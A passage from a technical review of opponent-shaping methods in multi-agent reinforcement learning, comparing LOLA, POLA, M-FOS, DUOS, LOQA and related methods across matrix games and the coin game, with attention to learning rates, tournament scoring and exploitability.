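| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | never settles | none | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Consistency reduces the damage but doesn't remove it, and the damage grows with the learning rate. Suppose the total is exactly 1, so that neither rider has any ordinary reason to change. If one pushes a little harder, the other's next update will be a little lower, and the one who pushed comes out ahead. Both riders correctly predict this, so both push. They could stay at 1 only if neither responded to pressure from the other, which would mean that neither was learning.

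Consistency doesn't guarantee convergence either. At a learning rate of 1.0, Willi and colleagues found two pairs of linear updates that satisfy their definition of consistency exactly. One pair brings the riders to a total of 2 in a single step, while the other triples their distance from a total of −1 at every step. COLA's runs converged, so its networks presumably learned something close to the first pair, but the consistency loss doesn't favour either one.

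Competitive gradient descent, which does no shaping, also converges in the tandem game at a learning rate of 1.0. It reaches a total of 1, which is better than COLA's result. At the same rate in the prisoner's dilemma, it converges to mutual defection, while COLA nearly reaches full cooperation. A plot that shows only whether the curves flatten would make competitive gradient descent look successful in both games.

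In the ultimatum game, the proposer splits $10 with the responder by offering either $5 or $2. At a rate of 0.2, every method settled on the unfair split. At a rate of 5, only COLA reliably reached the fair one. LOLA's formula suggests why the rate matters. If both players start at one half, with policies in log-odds, the responder's update turns towards rejecting unfair offers only when η is above 1/2. Willi and colleagues count the fair split as the socially desirable result, and most people would agree. But the higher rate moved $3 from the proposer to the responder without changing their joint return. Whether that counts as cooperation depends on a judgement about fairness, which joint return doesn't measure.

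### The rates behind published results

In the original LOLA paper, Foerster and colleagues treat the policy step size δ and the look-ahead rate η as separate quantities but report values only for δ. They used 0.005 for the experiments with sampled gradients, and 0.5 with exact gradients for the table that tests whether second-order LOLA can exploit LOLA. Readers most need the value of η, because the outcome in this game depends on whether η passes some threshold.

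Lee and colleagues state all three rates. In their tournament of matrix games, LOLA with opponent modelling had a step size and a look-ahead rate of 1, and the naive learner's rate was also 1. LOLA therefore used the right speed for its opponent in every game except matching pennies, where its discount factor was 0.9 and the naive learner's was 0.96. This put the naive learner's discounted return on a scale about two and a half times larger, so its real steps were probably about that much larger than LOLA predicted. Their version of POLA overestimated the naive learner's rate in matching pennies. Lee and colleagues sensibly adjusted POLA's rates to the payoff range of each game, so it assumed a rate of 2.5 there when the real one was 1. LOLA lost 0.02 per round to the naive learner in that game and POLA broke even, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell from these results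 how much misjudging a rate hurts performance.

The learning rate printed in a paper is sometimes not the one that produced its results. The clearest case is M-FOS in matching pennies, where the two reproductions mentioned earlier won 0.134 per round at the printed training rate of 0.0002 and 0.194 at the released script's rate of 0.002. Lee and colleagues also ran the released code itself, which won 0.194 as well, so their own program matches the original when both use the same rate. The printed rate therefore explains nearly all of the shortfall from the published score, and someone working from the paper alone would have concluded that the result doesn't replicate.

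Lee and colleagues trained SHAPER, a later shaping method, for the same tournament. Its learning rate also differs between the paper (0.01) and the released configuration files (0.1).

### A sweep over all three rates

The iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients takes so little compute that a reader with a laptop could learn more about how LOLA depends on its learning rates than the published experiments show. One possible experiment runs a LOLA agent against a naive learner.

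1. Give δ, η and λ five values each, spaced by roughly equal factors: 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, all applied to the discounted return. This makes 125 cells. The range straddles the threshold of 0.34 worked out above.
2. Draw 50 pairs of starting policies near random play and use the same 50 pairs in every cell. With 50 runs, a cell where half of them cooperate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.
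3. Give every run the same budget of 5,000 updates. Slow learners may not have finished by then, so count runs whose policies are still moving as a separate outcome, and double the budget for any cell that has more than a few of them.
4. Fix the criterion beforehand. A run might count as cooperative if each player, taken separately, cooperates in at least 90% of rounds. Record runs in which one player exploits the other under their own heading.
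5. Add control cells with η = 0 and with λ = 0.

The share of cooperative runs then fits into five square grids, one for each value of δ, with the assumed rate on one axis and the real rate on the other. The overall pattern is more informative than any single cell. If cooperation depends only on how strongly LOLA shapes its opponent, the share will change with the assumed rate and hardly at all with the real rate. If the accuracy of LOLA's prediction matters, the cooperative cells will cluster around the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. An experiment with a single shared rate could test only the five of the 125 cells in which all three rates are equal.

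Self-play needs a smaller grid of δ by η, with 25 cells. Adding some pairs whose members assume different rates would be useful, since two independently built agents would not necessarily assume the same one.

No published experiment appears to have varied LOLA's assumed rate while holding a naive opponent's real rate fixed, or the reverse. The closest result is for DUOS, which assumes no rate. In the last stage of its training, DUOS played naive learners with rates between 1 and 10 on the normalised return. In the tournament it played one with a rate of 25 and still brought it to cooperate. This is encouraging for learned update rules, but it tests only an opponent that learns faster than expected, and a slow one might be harder to bring to cooperate within 50 matches.

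Other untested cases are at least as relevant to practice. COLA's networks are trained for one shared learning rate, and it is unknown how they would perform against a partner with a different rate. LOLA also seems not to have been tested against an opponent whose rate changes during training. Most neural networks are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step during training, so a LOLA agent facing such a network would have no single correct value of η to assume.

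## Changing the opponent

LOLA's model can be wrong about the kind of opponent as well as how fast that opponent learns. LOLA predicts that the opponent will take a naive gradient step, but the opponent may be another LOLA agent, a learner of some other design, or an agent trained to exploit LOLA.

The table lists five kinds of opponent, roughly in order of how hard a test they set.

| Opponent | What the test can show | What a good result leaves open |
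|---|---|---|
| Scripted strategies | Whether the agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection | Whether it can change what a learner does |
| Naive learners | Whether it can influence the kind of learner it expects | What happens when that expectation is wrong |
| The same method from other training runs | Whether cooperation survives a change of partner | Whether it extends to other methods |
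| Other shaping methods | Whether two agents that both try to influence each other can cooperate | How it fares against methods nobody entered |
| An opponent trained to exploit it | How much a determined opponent can take | Whether a better search would find a stronger exploiter |

Testing agents with partners from other training runs matters because two agents that learn together can settle on a convention that other agents don't share. In chicken with the payoffs of Lee and colleagues, for example, player 1 might learn to swerve and player 2 to go straight in one run, while the roles are reversed in a second run. Each pair avoids crashes and averages 2.5 per player. If an experimenter swaps partners between the runs, one pair swerves together and gets 3 each, while the other crashes and gets 0. The average falls to 1.5, although every agent looked competent with its original partner.

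### LOLA's own evidence

In one of two tests of LOLA against other learners, Foerster and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament with four older algorithms. Two were forms of Q-learning, one estimating the value of each action and the other the value of each pair of actions. Policy hill-climbing gradually shifts probability towards the action that seems best. WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast") changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA with exact gradients had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma.

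Foerster and colleagues interpret this as LOLA successfully shaping the other algorithms. That may be right, but the tournament had no fixed tit-for-tat player as a control, so its results can't distinguish LOLA's shaping from the effect of facing a reciprocal partner.

The other test paired three gradient rules in the prisoner's dilemma: naive learning, LOLA and second-order LOLA. Each entry is the return per round of the rule named in the row.

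| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

A player does better with LOLA than with naive learning against every opponent in the table. Switching to LOLA gains 0.71 against a naive learner and 0.50 against a LOLA agent.

The most informative pairing is LOLA against a naive learner. The return formulas for this game imply that LOLA cooperated in about 55% of rounds and the naive learner in 63%, with later rounds discounted. Two naive learners cooperated in about 1%. LOLA therefore earned somewhat more than the naive learner, but the naive learner still earned more than it would have against another naive learner.

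Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. Even when this was true, it scored 0.13 lower than LOLA did against the same opponent. It also scored lower than LOLA against a naive learner. Foerster and colleagues concluded that there was no incentive to use higher-order LOLA, and suggested that two LOLA agents might be in equilibrium among learning rules of this kind.

The qualification matters because all three rules take local gradient steps. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary could instead search globally for a way to exploit LOLA, and they expected it to succeed unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium strategy. They left that test to future work.

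### The 2026 tournament in the prisoner's dilemma

Lee and colleagues compared newer shaping methods in one tournament. In the four matrix games, each pairing of agents played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match. Learners updated between matches. The score was the average reward per round over the whole lifetime, including the early matches when the agents were still learning.

The LOLA and POLA entrants used opponent modelling. The table gives the results for six of the nine entrants in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The last column gives each entrant's average against all eight opponents, including the three that the table leaves out: a variant of M-FOS that takes the history of play as input; COALA-PG, which has a long memory; and Reciprocator, which shapes its opponent through rewards tied to that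 opponent's returns.

| | LOLA | POLA | M-FOS | SHAPER | DUOS | Naive | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | – | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.76 | 2.90 | 1.96 |
| POLA | 1.39 | – | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.48 | 3.75 | 1.79 |
| M-FOS | 1.66 | 1.43 | – | 1.42 | 2.00 | 3.88 | 1.91 |
| SHAPER | 1.92 | 1.61 | 1.35 | – | 2.13 | 3.53 | 1.94 |
| DUOS | 2.58 | 1.28 | 1.73 | 1.93 | – | 3.96 | 2.18 |
| Naive | 2.60 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.57 | 0.90 | – | 1.64 |

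As in the 2017 result, LOLA scored slightly higher than the naive learner, and both benefited from the interaction. LOLA earned 2.90 and the learner 2.60, which means that between 75% and 86% of their moves were cooperative.

Against the same learner, POLA's return was 3.75 per round and the learner's was 1.26, only slightly above the return from mutual defection. POLA therefore ranks well above LOLA here if only the shaping agent's return is reported, but below it on joint return.

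When LOLA played POLA, they scored 1.34 and 1.39 respectively, and at most 18% of their moves were cooperative. Both methods belong to the same family and can bring a naive learner to cooperate, but both also predict that their opponent will take a naive step. The tournament doesn't show whether that false prediction caused the failure to cooperate. POLA also did badly against copies of itself, whereas LOLA came close to full cooperation with DUOS, so the problem may be more with POLA under these settings than with shaping agents in general.

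Most pairs of shaping methods did poorly, though. M-FOS and SHAPER scored 3.88 and 3.53 against the naive learner but only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other. Success against naive learners therefore poorly predicts how two shaping agents will perform against each other.

The mean score measures how much an agent earns, not whether it earns more than its opponent. An agent that earns 2.58 against an opponent's 2.76 therefore scores higher than one that earns 1.66 against 1.53. DUOS came first although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, and LOLA came second although it earned less in five of eight. Both did well because they reached high joint returns with some partners.

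### The other matrix games

In chicken, M-FOS earned 3.91 and SHAPER 3.92 against the naive learner, which learned to give way. When M-FOS and SHAPER played each other, neither usually gave way. M-FOS earned 0.06 and SHAPER 0.26, which implies a crash in about 94% of rounds. LOLA did almost as badly against each of them, but earned 2.54 against DUOS, which earned 2.44.

Matching pennies also shows that a method can exploit a naive learner and still do poorly against other opponents. M-FOS beat the naive learner but lost 0.35 per round to SHAPER. LOLA lost on average to each of its six opponents, by 0.02 to 0.16.

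In stag hunt, six of the seven methods scored similarly, with means between 3.34 and 3.67. Only Reciprocator scored clearly lower, at 2.76.

### How the entrants determine the ranks

To combine games with different payoffs, Lee and colleagues put each game's mean scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The normalised scale runs from the lowest to the highest score among the entrants, not over the full range the game allows. This stretches small differences in some games and compresses larger ones in others. Scores in chicken ran only from 1.34 to 1.56, so a difference of 0.1 per round moves a method by 0.45 on the normalised scale. The same difference moves it by 0.16 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.11 in stag hunt.

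Adding or removing a method also changes the scoring scale. Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to the methods compared in the game of chicken after calculating the first scores, and they published the scores with and without it.

| Method | Score without SHAPER | Normalised | Score with SHAPER | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.81 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| LOLA | 1.78 | 0.84 | 1.49 | 0.69 |
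| Reciprocator | 1.70 | 0.50 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1.64 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 0.87 |
| POLA | 1.60 | 0.04 | 1.34 | 0.01 |
| M-FOS | 1.60 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 |

The naive learner rose from fourth place to second, and its normalised score from 0.20 to 0.87, although it played no better against its original opponents. SHAPER goes straight, so a learner loses little if it gives way and a great deal if it doesn't.

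A weak entrant can affect the results as much as a strong one. In stag hunt, Reciprocator's score of 2.76 sets the bottom of the scale, which makes the other entrants look better. Leaving out its matches and recalculating the means from the published pairings raises DUOS's score from 3.42 to 3.54 but lowers its normalised score from 0.73 to about 0, because DUOS is then level with the naive learner at the bottom.

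The same recalculation over all four matrix games leaves DUOS in first place, but its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 0.21 to less than 0.1. LOLA drops from second to roughly level with POLA, behind SHAPER and M-FOS. Lee and colleagues' confidence intervals for the overall scores don't cover this uncertainty, because they come from resampling the training seeds with the list of entrants fixed.

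A method's raw mean also depends on which opponents are included. Without the naive learner, Reciprocator would rise from seventh to a tie for third in the prisoner's dilemma, while POLA would fall from fifth to seventh. Without DUOS, LOLA would fall from second to third, because DUOS was one of its best partners. Anyone choosing between methods should therefore start from the table of pairings and weight each opponent by how likely it is to appear in the intended use.

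### How much weight the tournament can bear

The paper is a preprint under review, and Lee and colleagues entered their own method, DUOS. They also chose the competing methods, the scoring rule and the length of a lifetime, and any of these choices could unintentionally favour DUOS. But they published the results of every pairing, including the many that DUOS lost, so readers can redo the ranking.

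The entrants had very different amounts of training. LOLA, POLA and the naive learner started each lifetime from scratch and had only 50 matches to learn. M-FOS had already trained on about four million lifetimes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it had trained against a naive learner with the same learning rate as the one in the tournament, so its result of 3.88 against that learner doesn't test it on a new kind of opponent.

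The ranking can also depend on how many matches are played. An earlier version of DUOS would have placed first in the prisoner's dilemma after 50 matches but third after ten.

Unlike M-FOS and the naive learner, LOLA and POLA also had to estimate the opponent's policy from the 20 rounds they had just played, although they knew both players' payoffs. They fitted their model of the opponent for 50 steps after the first match but only one step after each later match, so the model may have lagged behind an opponent that was changing quickly. LOLA might have done better with direct access to the opponent's parameters, which it had in most of the 2017 experiments.

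These caveats cast more doubt on the ranking than on the results of individual pairings. Only an unusual bias would produce a 94% crash rate between two methods that each scored over 3.9 against a naive learner. The finding that shaping agents often fail with each other doesn't depend on how the scores are normalised.

### Opponents trained to exploit

None of the tournament's entrants trained specifically against LOLA. Lee and colleagues trained exploiters, but only against DUOS. Their exploiter is a small neural network that receives DUOS's current policy before each match and then outputs its own. They trained it with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network's weights and move towards those that score well. This method is close to the global search that Foerster and colleagues had in mind.

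Exploitability here is the exploiter's return minus the return a reference player gets against the same agent. The reference player is tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and, in matching pennies, a player that chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Low exploitability is good evidence that an agent is hard to exploit only if the search for exploiters was thorough, because the search may have missed a stronger one.

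DUOS had also faced exploiters during training. In each of six rounds, Lee and colleagues trained a new exploiter against the current version and added it to the pool of opponents. In matching pennies, this cut exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144, with a reduction in all ten runs. DUOS also went from beating three of its six tournament opponents to beating all six. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell only from 0.106 to 0.078. Two of the five runs showed no improvement, so the change could easily be due to chance.

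Chicken shows why a table of results should report exploitability separately from score. In a tournament without SHAPER, a version of DUOS trained on chicken scored 2.11 by giving way to players who go straight, compared with 1.81 for the version trained on the prisoner's dilemma. However, its exploitability was 0.885, against 0.020 for the other version, and it finished third where the other finished first, because M-FOS and POLA gained even more from its swerving.

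Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS beat LOLA in chicken once M-FOS could choose its opening policy. M-FOS doesn't rely on local gradient steps through its opponent's update, so it falls outside the family of opponents that Foerster and colleagues tested. This is some evidence that LOLA can lose heavily to such an opponent, at least in a game that rewards whoever commits first.

### Training against a mixture of opponents

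M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, which may be why they couldn't cooperate with each other. Another result from Lee and colleagues supports this explanation. The tournament version of M-FOS had the second-lowest self-play score of the nine entrants in the prisoner's dilemma. But when they trained M-FOS on a curriculum that began with naive learners and gradually replaced them with a second M-FOS agent, the pairs averaged 2.99, just below the score of 3 for mutual cooperation. The agents in each pair had trained together, however, so they may not cooperate as well with partners from other runs.

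*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why the mixture matters. It uses the standard prisoner's dilemma with 2 added to every payoff, so mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0. The agents optimise their return over a long series of matches while a naive opponent keeps learning.

When trained only against naive learners, such an agent learns extortion, even if it starts by always defecting. When two agents that have learned extortion play each other, each copies the other's moves strongly enough to make cooperation more rewarding than defection, and each is harder to extort than a naive learner. With further training, both become more cooperative.

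Meulemans and colleagues then trained shaping agents in groups, using memory-one policies and exact gradients. Groups that included naive learners reached cooperation, whereas groups without them stayed in mutual defection. Naive learners give a shaping agent a reason to abandon constant defection, because it can earn more by teaching them to cooperate. The other shaping agents then give it a reason to stop extorting.

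A second experiment with neural networks showed that the mixture was not sufficient to produce cooperation. A naive learner usually averages its update over a batch of games played in parallel, which dilutes the effect of the shaping agent's action in any one game. In a batch of 16 games, one action has about a sixteenth of the effect it would have if the learner updated on a single game. COALA-PG, the training method that Meulemans and colleagues propose, scales down the reward from the current match by the same factor so that the agent doesn't neglect its influence on later matches. Agents trained this way in a mixed group cooperated with each other. The whole group defected when the same network trained in the same kind of group with the M-FOS rule, which lacks this correction.

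Changing the partner reversed that failure. In a group where COALA-PG agents played M-FOS agents and both also played naive learners, COALA-PG averaged 0.850 and M-FOS 0.853, close to the score of 1 for full cooperation. M-FOS agents defected against each other but cooperated with COALA-PG agents, and a self-play test would have missed that cooperation.

The same explanation also explains a puzzling property of LOLA. The usual version simulates the opponent taking one naive learning step, but a LOLA agent can also simulate many. The simulated learner starts from the real opponent's current policy. After a few steps it still resembles that opponent, which in self-play is another shaping agent, but after many steps it has become a fully adapted naive learner.

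Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but got low returns when they looked many steps ahead. To find out why, they fixed a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner cooperated on unfair terms, so the LOLA agents had learned extortion rather than constant defection. They got low returns against each other because neither gave in. Looking further ahead makes LOLA better at exploiting a naive learner but worse at cooperating with a copy of itself.

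Meulemans and colleagues chose not to test COALA-PG against LOLA because they considered the match unfair. COALA-PG would play many lifetimes against freshly started LOLA agents and learn how they learn, while LOLA could not observe COALA-PG's own updates. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA. The match would still be worth running to find out how LOLA fares against a determined exploiter.

The mixture may work without naive learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) replaced them with fixed memory-one players whose five probabilities they drew at random. Each learning agent, a recurrent network with memory of the whole game, played half its 100-round games against these players and half against another learning agent, without being told which kind of opponent it faced.

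The random players do little to teach cooperation directly, because they rarely copy an agent's moves consistently enough to make cooperation worthwhile. But playing against them rewards an agent for working out its opponent's behavior during the game and adapting to it. Such an agent behaves like a naive learner on a faster timescale, which another agent can exploit.

Weis and colleagues tested this step separately. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt to random players and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. With one of their two training methods, the extorter averaged about 1.25 per round, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. When they trained two extorters against each other, both moved towards cooperation, but some pairs trained with that same method later went back to defecting.

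In the full mixture, agents trained with either method reached cooperation over ten seeds. Two controls ended in defection. In the first, the learning agents met only each other. In the second, they met the full mixture but were given a description of each opponent at the start, so they did not have to infer whom they faced. The second control is stronger evidence because it kept the same opponents and removed only the agents' uncertainty about them. In the first, Weis and colleagues also removed the random players from the pretraining data for one of the methods, which makes the comparison less clean for that method.

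Both studies support training against mixed opponents, but they share several authors and rest mainly on the prisoner's dilemma. No code is available for COALA-PG, and Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its mixed-group result with their own reconstruction. They also trained a version of DUOS purely in self-play, and it reached full cooperation within about ten matches. However, its training credited each copy with the pair's average return instead of its own, which removes the conflict of interest that makes the game a dilemma.

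The agents that cooperated in the mixed groups had trained with each other, so they may not cooperate with agents they haven't trained with. An experimenter could test this by training several groups separately, each with its own random players or naive learners, and pairing agents from different groups only after training ends.

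## The coin game: rules, versions and reported cooperation

The games described so far have two actions and policies that can be written as five numbers. The coin game keeps the conflict of the prisoner's dilemma but spreads each decision over several moves on a grid. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich proposed it in 2017, and it has become the usual test of whether a shaping method still works with neural networks.

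### The dilemma in coins

Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear at random positions. A player collects a coin by stepping onto it and earns 1 point whatever its colour. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

Suppose that half the coins are red, and that when both players want a coin, each gets it half the time. The table gives a player's average points for every four coins that appear.

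| | Other player leaves this player's coins | Other player goes for every coin |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the other's coins | 2 | −1 |
| Goes for every coin | 3 | 0 |

The zero is the score when both players collect coins of either colour. Each earns 2 points by taking one coin of its own colour and one of the other's, and loses 2 when the other player takes its remaining coin. Going for every coin always scores 1 point more than holding back, yet both players do better if both hold back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The constant k from the one-round games is 2 + 1 − 3 + 0 = 0, as with the standard payoffs, so cooperation again has to come from repetition.

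Cooperation benefits the players slightly more here than in the standard game. A player who leaves the other's coin gives up 1 point and gives the other player 3, compared with 1 and 2, because the coin's owner avoids losing 2 and can also collect it for 1. These figures are per coin and don't account for two greedy players clearing the grid faster, since the nearer player usually reaches each coin first.

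The usual measure of cooperation is the own-coin share, the fraction of collected coins that match the collector's colour. A matching pickup adds 1 to the players' joint return, and any other pickup adds 1 and subtracts 2. With an own-coin share of s, the joint return per pickup is therefore

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

Players who collect coins indiscriminately have a 50% share of own-colour coins and a joint return of zero. A share of 60% brings only a fifth of the gain from full cooperation. The share also does not reflect how many coins the players collect. Players who wander at random have a share of 50% too, so experimenters should report the number of coins alongside it.

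### What the grid adds

The coin game has no "cooperate" action, so a player must learn to reach coins before it can learn to treat the two colours differently. Reciprocity is harder, because a player who has lost a coin must remember the loss until a coin of the other colour appears and then reach that coin first.

Foerster and colleagues used recurrent networks that took a four-layer grid as input, with two layers for the players' positions and two for the coins. The expected return of such policies has no exact formula, so the agents estimated their gradients from batches of 4,000 games.

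LOLA's shaping term needs an estimate of ∇₁∇₂V₂, which measures how player 1's parameters affect player 2's gradient. Write g₁,ₗ for the change in player 1's parameters that would make its action at step l more likely, and g₂,ₗ for the same quantity for player 2. The estimate is the average over sampled games of

Σₜ γᵗ r₂,ₜ (Σₗ≤ₜ g₁,ₗ)(Σₗ≤ₜ g₂,ₗ)ᵀ

where r₂,ₜ is player 2's reward at step t. Each reward multiplies every earlier choice by one player with every earlier choice by the other. By the fiftieth step that makes 2,500 pairs of choices for a single reward, and most of them had nothing to do with it. The estimate is right on average, but any one batch can be far off.

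### Versions of the game

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, trained an agent against a "detective", a network that examines the agent's policy and tries to give the best reply to it. The agent then updates its policy along the gradient of its own return, taken through the detective's reply. This replaces LOLA's prediction of a single learning step by the opponent with an estimate of the policy the opponent would reach after learning for a long time.

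Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, dropped the opponent's learning step. LOQA assumes that the opponent chooses action b in situation s with probability proportional to exp Q₂(s, b), where Q₂ is the opponent's expected return after that action. The agent can then make the opponent more likely to choose an action by raising its expected return.

| | LOLA | POLA and Best Response Shaping | M-FOS | LOQA |
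|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | not stated | 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 | 3 × 3, and up to 7 × 7 |
| Colour of the next coin | random | alternates | not stated | not stated |
| Steps per episode | not stated | 50 | 16, in series of 16 episodes | 50 |
| Both players arrive together | red collects, in the released code | both collect | not stated | not stated |
| Discount factor | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 within an episode | 0.7 in the text, 0.96 in the settings |
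| Main score | own-coin share, points per episode | average reward per step | unit not stated | average reward per step |

How the game handles ties can remove the dilemma. Two players who reach a coin together end up on the same cell, so they are equally far from the next coin. If both keep taking a shortest path, every later coin is also a tie. When both collect a tied coin, each earns 1 and the coin's owner loses 2, so two greedy players still average zero.

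Zhao and colleagues report that the released LOLA code always broke ties in favour of red. If both players chased every coin, red would collect all of them after the first tie, earning 1 point per coin while blue lost 1 on average. Mutual cooperation would give red half a point per coin, so red would do better under mutual greed. Learned policies are partly random, which would prevent many of these ties, but the two players would still face different incentives.

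The colour rule affects how soon a player can retaliate. If colours alternate and red takes a blue coin, the next coin is red, so blue can retaliate immediately by taking it. If colours are random, the next red coin is on average the second to appear.

Whether players can stand still also matters. A player with only the four directions to choose from has to move at every step, so when the only coin belongs to the other player, a cooperator must keep walking without stepping on it. With a fifth action, it could wait. Neither Foerster and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues state how many actions their players had. A version that kept one coin of each colour on the grid would give each player a coin of its own to pursue at all times, so a player would lose less time by holding back than in the one-coin game that Foerster and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues describe.

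The scores also use different units. Lu and colleagues report values as high as 44.26 without stating a unit. A player can earn at most 1 point per step, so these cannot be totals for one episode of 16 steps. If they are undiscounted, unscaled totals over 16 episodes (256 steps), 44.26 corresponds to about 0.17 points per step.

*Searching with Opponent-Awareness* (Phan, 2021) uses the game to test agents that plan. At every move, each agent simulates possible continuations and uses LOLA's update within the search to model the other player's choices. Each game lasts 50 steps, and the paper measures social welfare as the undiscounted sum of all players' rewards. A high score in this version would be evidence about search with an accurate simulator, not about what two networks learn over thousands of games.

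For these reasons, a score from one version is little help in judging a method tested in another. A fair comparison requires running every method in the same program, with the same rules for ties and colours, the same episode length and the same unit for scores.

### Returns between agents of the same kind

In the original experiment, Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents in 10 runs. Naive learners collected coins indiscriminately. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour, which amounts to a joint return of 0.6 per pickup, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

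When the agents had to estimate each other's policies from observed play, the share fell to about 60%, or a joint return of 0.2 per pickup. Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the estimated parameters, since LOLA's update depends on the other agent's exact network weights, which an agent cannot recover from observed play.

Both results support the claim about joint return, though the second does so only weakly. They do not show reciprocity, because agents that always left each other's coins alone would have an even higher share. In this game, Foerster and colleagues did not test scripted partners or pair a LOLA agent with a naive learner.

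LOLA did much worse in Zhao and colleagues' version of the coin game. Its agents quickly learned to defect, and training was highly unstable after that. Zhao and colleagues tried eight look-ahead rates and got similar results. This doesn't directly contradict the 80% figure, because they had also changed the gradient estimator, shortened the episodes, enlarged the network and corrected the ties.

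POLA did far better in the same program. Its agents earned close to the maximum cooperative reward, which Zhao and colleagues give as 1/3 per step for each player, and collected a larger proportion of their own coins than LOLA agents did. POLA agents cooperated slightly less when they used opponent modelling. One coin game run took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, whereas most of the team's experiments with one-step memory in the iterated prisoner's dilemma took minutes. Such long runs limit how many seeds and settings a coin game study can cover.

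### Tests of reciprocity

A scripted defector in the coin game takes the shortest path to every coin. An agent that always cooperates loses heavily to it, while an agent that also collects every coin scores about zero. Zhao and colleagues found that POLA agents scored close to zero against this partner. Since the same agents cooperated with each other, the result supports the claims of both reciprocity and high joint return. It does not test whether POLA agents can influence a different learner.

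Aghajohari and colleagues trained POLA agents with the released code and compared them with Best Response Shaping. The table also includes the later LOQA result, which comes from a separate set of matches. All figures are average rewards per step.

| Agent | Seeds | Against its own kind | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | scripted | 0.34 | −0.31 |
| POLA, retrained | 6 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
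| Best Response Shaping | 3 | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| LOQA | 10 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

The retrained POLA agents earned about two-thirds of what two agents that always cooperate earn, well below the near-maximum score that Zhao and colleagues reported under the same rules. One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues scored agents against their training partners, whereas the later comparison paired each agent with itself.

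Best Response Shaping almost matched the constant cooperators in self-play, but part of its training rewards cooperation between copies of the agent. The agent trains against its own copy as well as against the detective, and in self-play the gradient passes through both roles. Aghajohari and colleagues proved that in a symmetric game this self-play training is equivalent to rewarding each copy with the pair's joint return. When they removed it, the agents resembled extortioners and did not cooperate with copies of themselves. The self-play result of 0.33 is therefore weak evidence that selfish training leads to cooperation.

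The tests against other partners are more informative. The score of −0.11 against an always-defect partner is about two-thirds of the way from unconditional cooperation to complete retaliation. POLA retaliated more strongly, so on this test alone it would look better at reciprocating.

That order reversed against an opponent that used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game against the fixed agent before each move and picks the move that did best. The search approximates the best reply, so it indicates whether a selfish player has reason to cooperate with the agent. It cooperated with Best Response Shaping, and both players scored close to what two constant cooperators earn. Against POLA, it earned more by sometimes taking POLA's coins than it would have by always cooperating.

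The copying strength ρ from the prisoner's dilemma suggests an explanation. A selfish player compares what it gets after cooperating with what it gets after defecting, and retaliation determines only the second amount. POLA's 0.23 in self-play suggests that it takes some of its partner's coins even when the partner takes none of POLA's. If so, a player gets less from cooperating with POLA than it would if POLA left its coins alone, and strong retaliation does not make up the difference. The always-defect test alone would not detect this.

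An approximate search can also miss a profitable defection, so the cooperation with Best Response Shaping shows only that this search found none. The agents were fixed during the test, so the result is evidence that they reciprocate, not that the method changes what another learner learns to do. A fourth partner, which always cooperates, tests for the opposite fault of exploiting a player who never retaliates. Aghajohari and colleagues plot the returns against this partner but discuss only the other three.

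According to the LOQA paper, the method combines most of POLA's retaliation with most of the self-play return of Best Response Shaping. In these matches, LOQA earned 0.30, about 86% of the 0.35 earned by two constant cooperators. These figures support the claims about joint return and reciprocity, although Lee and colleagues later failed to reproduce the method's performance. The paper's two discount factors would matter in any further attempt, because a reward three steps away counts for 0.34 of an immediate one at a discount factor of 0.7, and for 0.88 at 0.96.

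Aghajohari and colleagues also tested LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on larger grids, with three seeds each. To allow for longer walks, they multiplied each return by the greatest possible distance between a player and a coin, which is 2 on a 3 × 3 grid and 6 on a 7 × 7 grid. Their strongest criterion requires a scaled return of at least 0.2 in self-play and at least −0.2 against always-defect. Every LOQA run met it on grids up to 6 × 6, and two of the three runs met it on the 7 × 7 grid. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3.

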